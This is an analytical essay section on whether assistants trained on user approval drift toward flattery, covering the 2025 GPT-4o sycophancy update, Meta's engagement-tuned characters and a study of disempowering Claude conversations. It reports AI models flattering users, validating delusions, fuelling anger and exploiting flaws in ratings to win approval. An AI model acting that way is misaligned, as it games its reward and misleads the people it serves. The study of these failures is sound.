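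The trials may understate what a capable system could do, because the researchers fixed each assistant's behaviour in advance, gave everyone in a group the same treatment, and deliberately kept it mild. Cheng's team, for instance, chose quarrels with fairly low stakes. No assistant in these trials could try different approaches on one person and keep the one that worked, whereas the language models that learned to exploit 2% of their simulated users could.

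For the same reason, the trials are relevant to premise 2, that a system can influence what registers as satisfaction, but barely relevant to premise 3, that influencing people is easier than serving them. An assistant that gave better advice might have earned higher ratings than one that flattered, but none of the trials compared the two with equal resources put into each.

A trial could test this by letting an assistant learn from the same people's ratings for several months, then showing its answers to them and to newcomers. If both groups thought the answers had improved, the assistant had probably learned to serve people better. If only the long-term users thought so, it might simply have learned their particular needs. To rule that out, the researchers would also need ratings from a third group who started with the same needs and tastes but spent those months without the assistant.

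## What records of deployed assistants show

Some companies train their assistants on feedback from users, but without the comparison groups a controlled trial would need. These companies' records cover real decisions by millions of people, including a few days in 2025 when ChatGPT flattered almost everyone who used it.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea, however impractical or harmful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing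 instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

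An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has 34% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply scores 0.66 × 2 − 0.34 × 3, or 0.3 points, higher overall. Raising the thumbs signal's weight to 38% cuts that lead to 0.1. Raising it again to 42% puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

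OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before the release. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it, but a trial that measures only what users like can't detect a fault that they like. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called a mistake.

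The episode was feedback gaming, since the model won approval and there was no sign that it had changed what people valued. A few days would have been too short for their values to change much. Its training probably didn't reward changing them either, if the ratings came from conversations with earlier versions.

OpenAI published two accounts, which suggest different remedies. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but any users whose preferences the assistant had changed would judge it by their new ones. In the second, OpenAI promised to block a release over bad behaviour even if users in a trial preferred the new model. This is a better safeguard against wireheading because the people whom the model might have influenced don't make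 the final judgement.

### Meta's engaging characters

Unlike OpenAI, which made its model flattering by accident, Meta deliberately made its chatbots more engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions after the public launch, between August 2024 and April 2025. It typically tested each new version for a week by giving it to a random tenth of users and comparing them with another tenth who kept the old one.

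The researchers measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and, among those who used them at all, how much they used them (depth). Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Some of this was probably better service. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from about 27% to 16%, and the characters lectured people less. They also became more positive, and some began to send pictures without being asked. The version that introduced unrequested pictures, along with other improvements, raised breadth by 2.1%. Specialising made the model worse at hard mathematics, where version 7 scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the general model Meta had started from.

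Meta's tests had a randomly chosen control group, which most records of deployed assistants lack. But Nie and colleagues report only how much people used the characters, not whether they were happier, lonelier or glad of the time they spent. We therefore can't tell from the tests whether people enjoyed a character more or found it harder to leave.

### Why users' signals made a poor reward

Meta's main reward came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, such as answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward.

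- People often don't rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer. A model trained on their ratings therefore prefers a long answer to a useful question.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or saying good night, so the model learns to favour flattery.
- The ratio of good to bad ratings differs between kinds of request, such as romantic role-play and making images. The model can predict ratings well by recognising the kind of request, without judging the reply.
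- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

All four are flaws in what a rating measures, and an assistant could exploit them without changing its users. Meta ended up using the predictions only to help choose replies for training examples.

Annotators' rankings could mislead training too. The preference model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. When Meta tried version 12 on real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Training had produced replies that the preference model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% on users' conversations as a warning.

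Version 12 suggests that engagement is harder to maximise, at least with present methods, than proponents of the wireheading argument assume. Meta had to stop optimising well short of the highest score because its model of what people find engaging was unreliable. A superintelligence would presumably have a much better model, so it could optimise much harder before it had the same problem.

Meta's training also had a very short planning horizon, because it scored one reply at a time and didn't reward a reply for starting a habit. But Meta judged each new version by a week of people's behaviour, and trained the next one on recent conversations. If a version happened to be habit-forming, it would do well in that week and Meta would be more likely to keep it, although none of Meta's results show that this happened.

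### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Usage figures also leave out what people and assistants say to each other. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations, classified them and summarised groups of similar ones. On a set that people had also labelled, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale from none to severe.

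The researchers count a person as disempowered if she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for each outcome. They also looked for signs that the outcome had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
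|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01–0.076% | none found |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column includes moderate as well as severe cases. All the rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

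Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had confirmed. Most people who had adopted such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. The true rates may be higher than those in the table, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the assistant.

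Few of these cases resemble wireheading. The most common problem was false belief, which differs from pleasure, craving and new desires. Craving may have played a part when people consulted Claude compulsively and kept returning after saying they meant to manage alone. Distorted value judgements come closest to replaced desires, and the researchers found no sign that any occurred that week. But their method depends on people noticing a change and objecting to it, which someone whose values had changed might not do.

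The study also had no control group. A man who believes his colleagues are spying on him may have believed it for years, and without Claude he might have found an internet forum that agreed with him. Because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't see whether such suspicions grew over months of use.

### Ratings of disempowering conversations

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or made a judgement that wasn't her own, often because she regretted it.

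So a company that trained on these ratings would penalise bad advice that people came back to complain about, but reward a false belief that nobody had noticed.

The comparison with the average is hard to interpret because many thumbs-down ratings are presumably for failures at ordinary tasks, such as code that doesn't run. These lower the average and make every other kind of conversation look popular. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also don't know how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them. Cheng's team did make that comparison in randomised experiments, and people rated the flattering replies higher.

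Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June probably doesn't fully explain the rise, which took several months, because a change of model alone should have had an immediate effect. People were also discussing more personal subjects, but the share rose within those subjects too, so that shift can't explain the whole rise either. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

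Or the people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose that out of 100 rated conversations, 5 have potential for disempowerment and 40 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model halves the complaints, 80 rated conversations remain, and the share with potential for disempowerment rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though the assistant's behavior changed only in that it failed less often. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause, and the rise is weak evidence that Claude was changing its users.

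Anthropic doesn't train Claude only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a preference model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into a disempowering reply, such as a direct verdict on a moral question that the user should perhaps settle herself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from samples of different sizes. Selecting from a larger sample optimises harder for the model's score, but it made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

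This preference model therefore seems to lack the bias in users' ratings, but it doesn't discourage disempowerment either. If Anthropic wants less disempowerment, it will probably have to reward something else as well. The conversations were artificial, though, and the model that judged the replies sometimes classified the same advice differently because one reply included a phrase such as "but you know best".

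### People who want to be told

Sharma and colleagues suggest another explanation for the high ratings: people may have a robust desire to defer. In the conversations with potential for disempowerment, users had usually asked for what Claude gave them. They asked who was right, what to do and what to write, and they seldom argued with the answer.

Deferring to someone can be reasonable. Patients defer to doctors, and a person who dislikes writing difficult letters may be happy to leave them to an assistant for life. Judging by their behaviour, these users preferred to defer, but it is harder to know whether they would endorse that preference on reflection. Someone who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" probably wouldn't, but most users left no such comment.

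If the desire to defer is common and lasting, it weakens the case that an assistant would need to change people to satisfy them. Someone who wants to be told what to do, and is content with whatever the assistant decides, is already about as easy to satisfy as a user can be, so an assistant could earn high ratings from her without changing her desires. It would also have a great deal of influence over her, which it could use if it later had something to gain.

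### What developers say they optimise for

Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character the company wants Claude to have, treats reliance similarly. Reliance is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to.

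In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, an August 2025 post, OpenAI said it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It said it also tracks whether they return each day, week or month as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but a person with a compulsive habit would return every day too.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version of the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, in October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that did this consistently would not encourage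 the kind of dependence that Sharma and colleagues describe.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also takes a position between revealed and reflective preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warnings against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. If someone asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret sending it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

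This deals sensibly with the danger that a machine might override people in the name of their idealised selves. It gives less guidance about influence, though a model can affect what a person decides by choosing which considerations to raise. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A user who asks the assistant to make every decision for her would be a difficult case, since following her wishes and strengthening her agency require different replies.

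Nie and colleagues define their goal for Meta's characters as improving engagement, and they contrast the characters with assistants whose main purpose is to be knowledgeable and helpful. Premise 1, that the system does whatever maximises people's apparent satisfaction, is therefore closer to the truth for the characters than for Claude or ChatGPT, where users' approval is one influence among several.

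### Whether the models comply

A developer's published aims are weak evidence of how its model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, gives the GPT-4o update as an example, noting that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. Following the Model Spec was also one of the things OpenAI rewarded in training, but the updated model was still sycophantic.

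OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that took place a month before Anthropic published its constitution, so their data provide a baseline for later comparisons but can't show whether the constitution made a difference.

The law adds little pressure on this point. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do.

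Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI investigated its own failure, Meta's engineers reported their own successes, and two Anthropic employees led the study of Claude. All three companies published some findings that made them look bad, which is a reason to take the work seriously, but they decided what to measure and what to release. Outside researchers can test whether an assistant flatters people, but they usually can't find out how much weight its training gave to users' approval. In the example with two reward signals, a shift of eight percentage points in that weight was enough to make a frank model flatter users.
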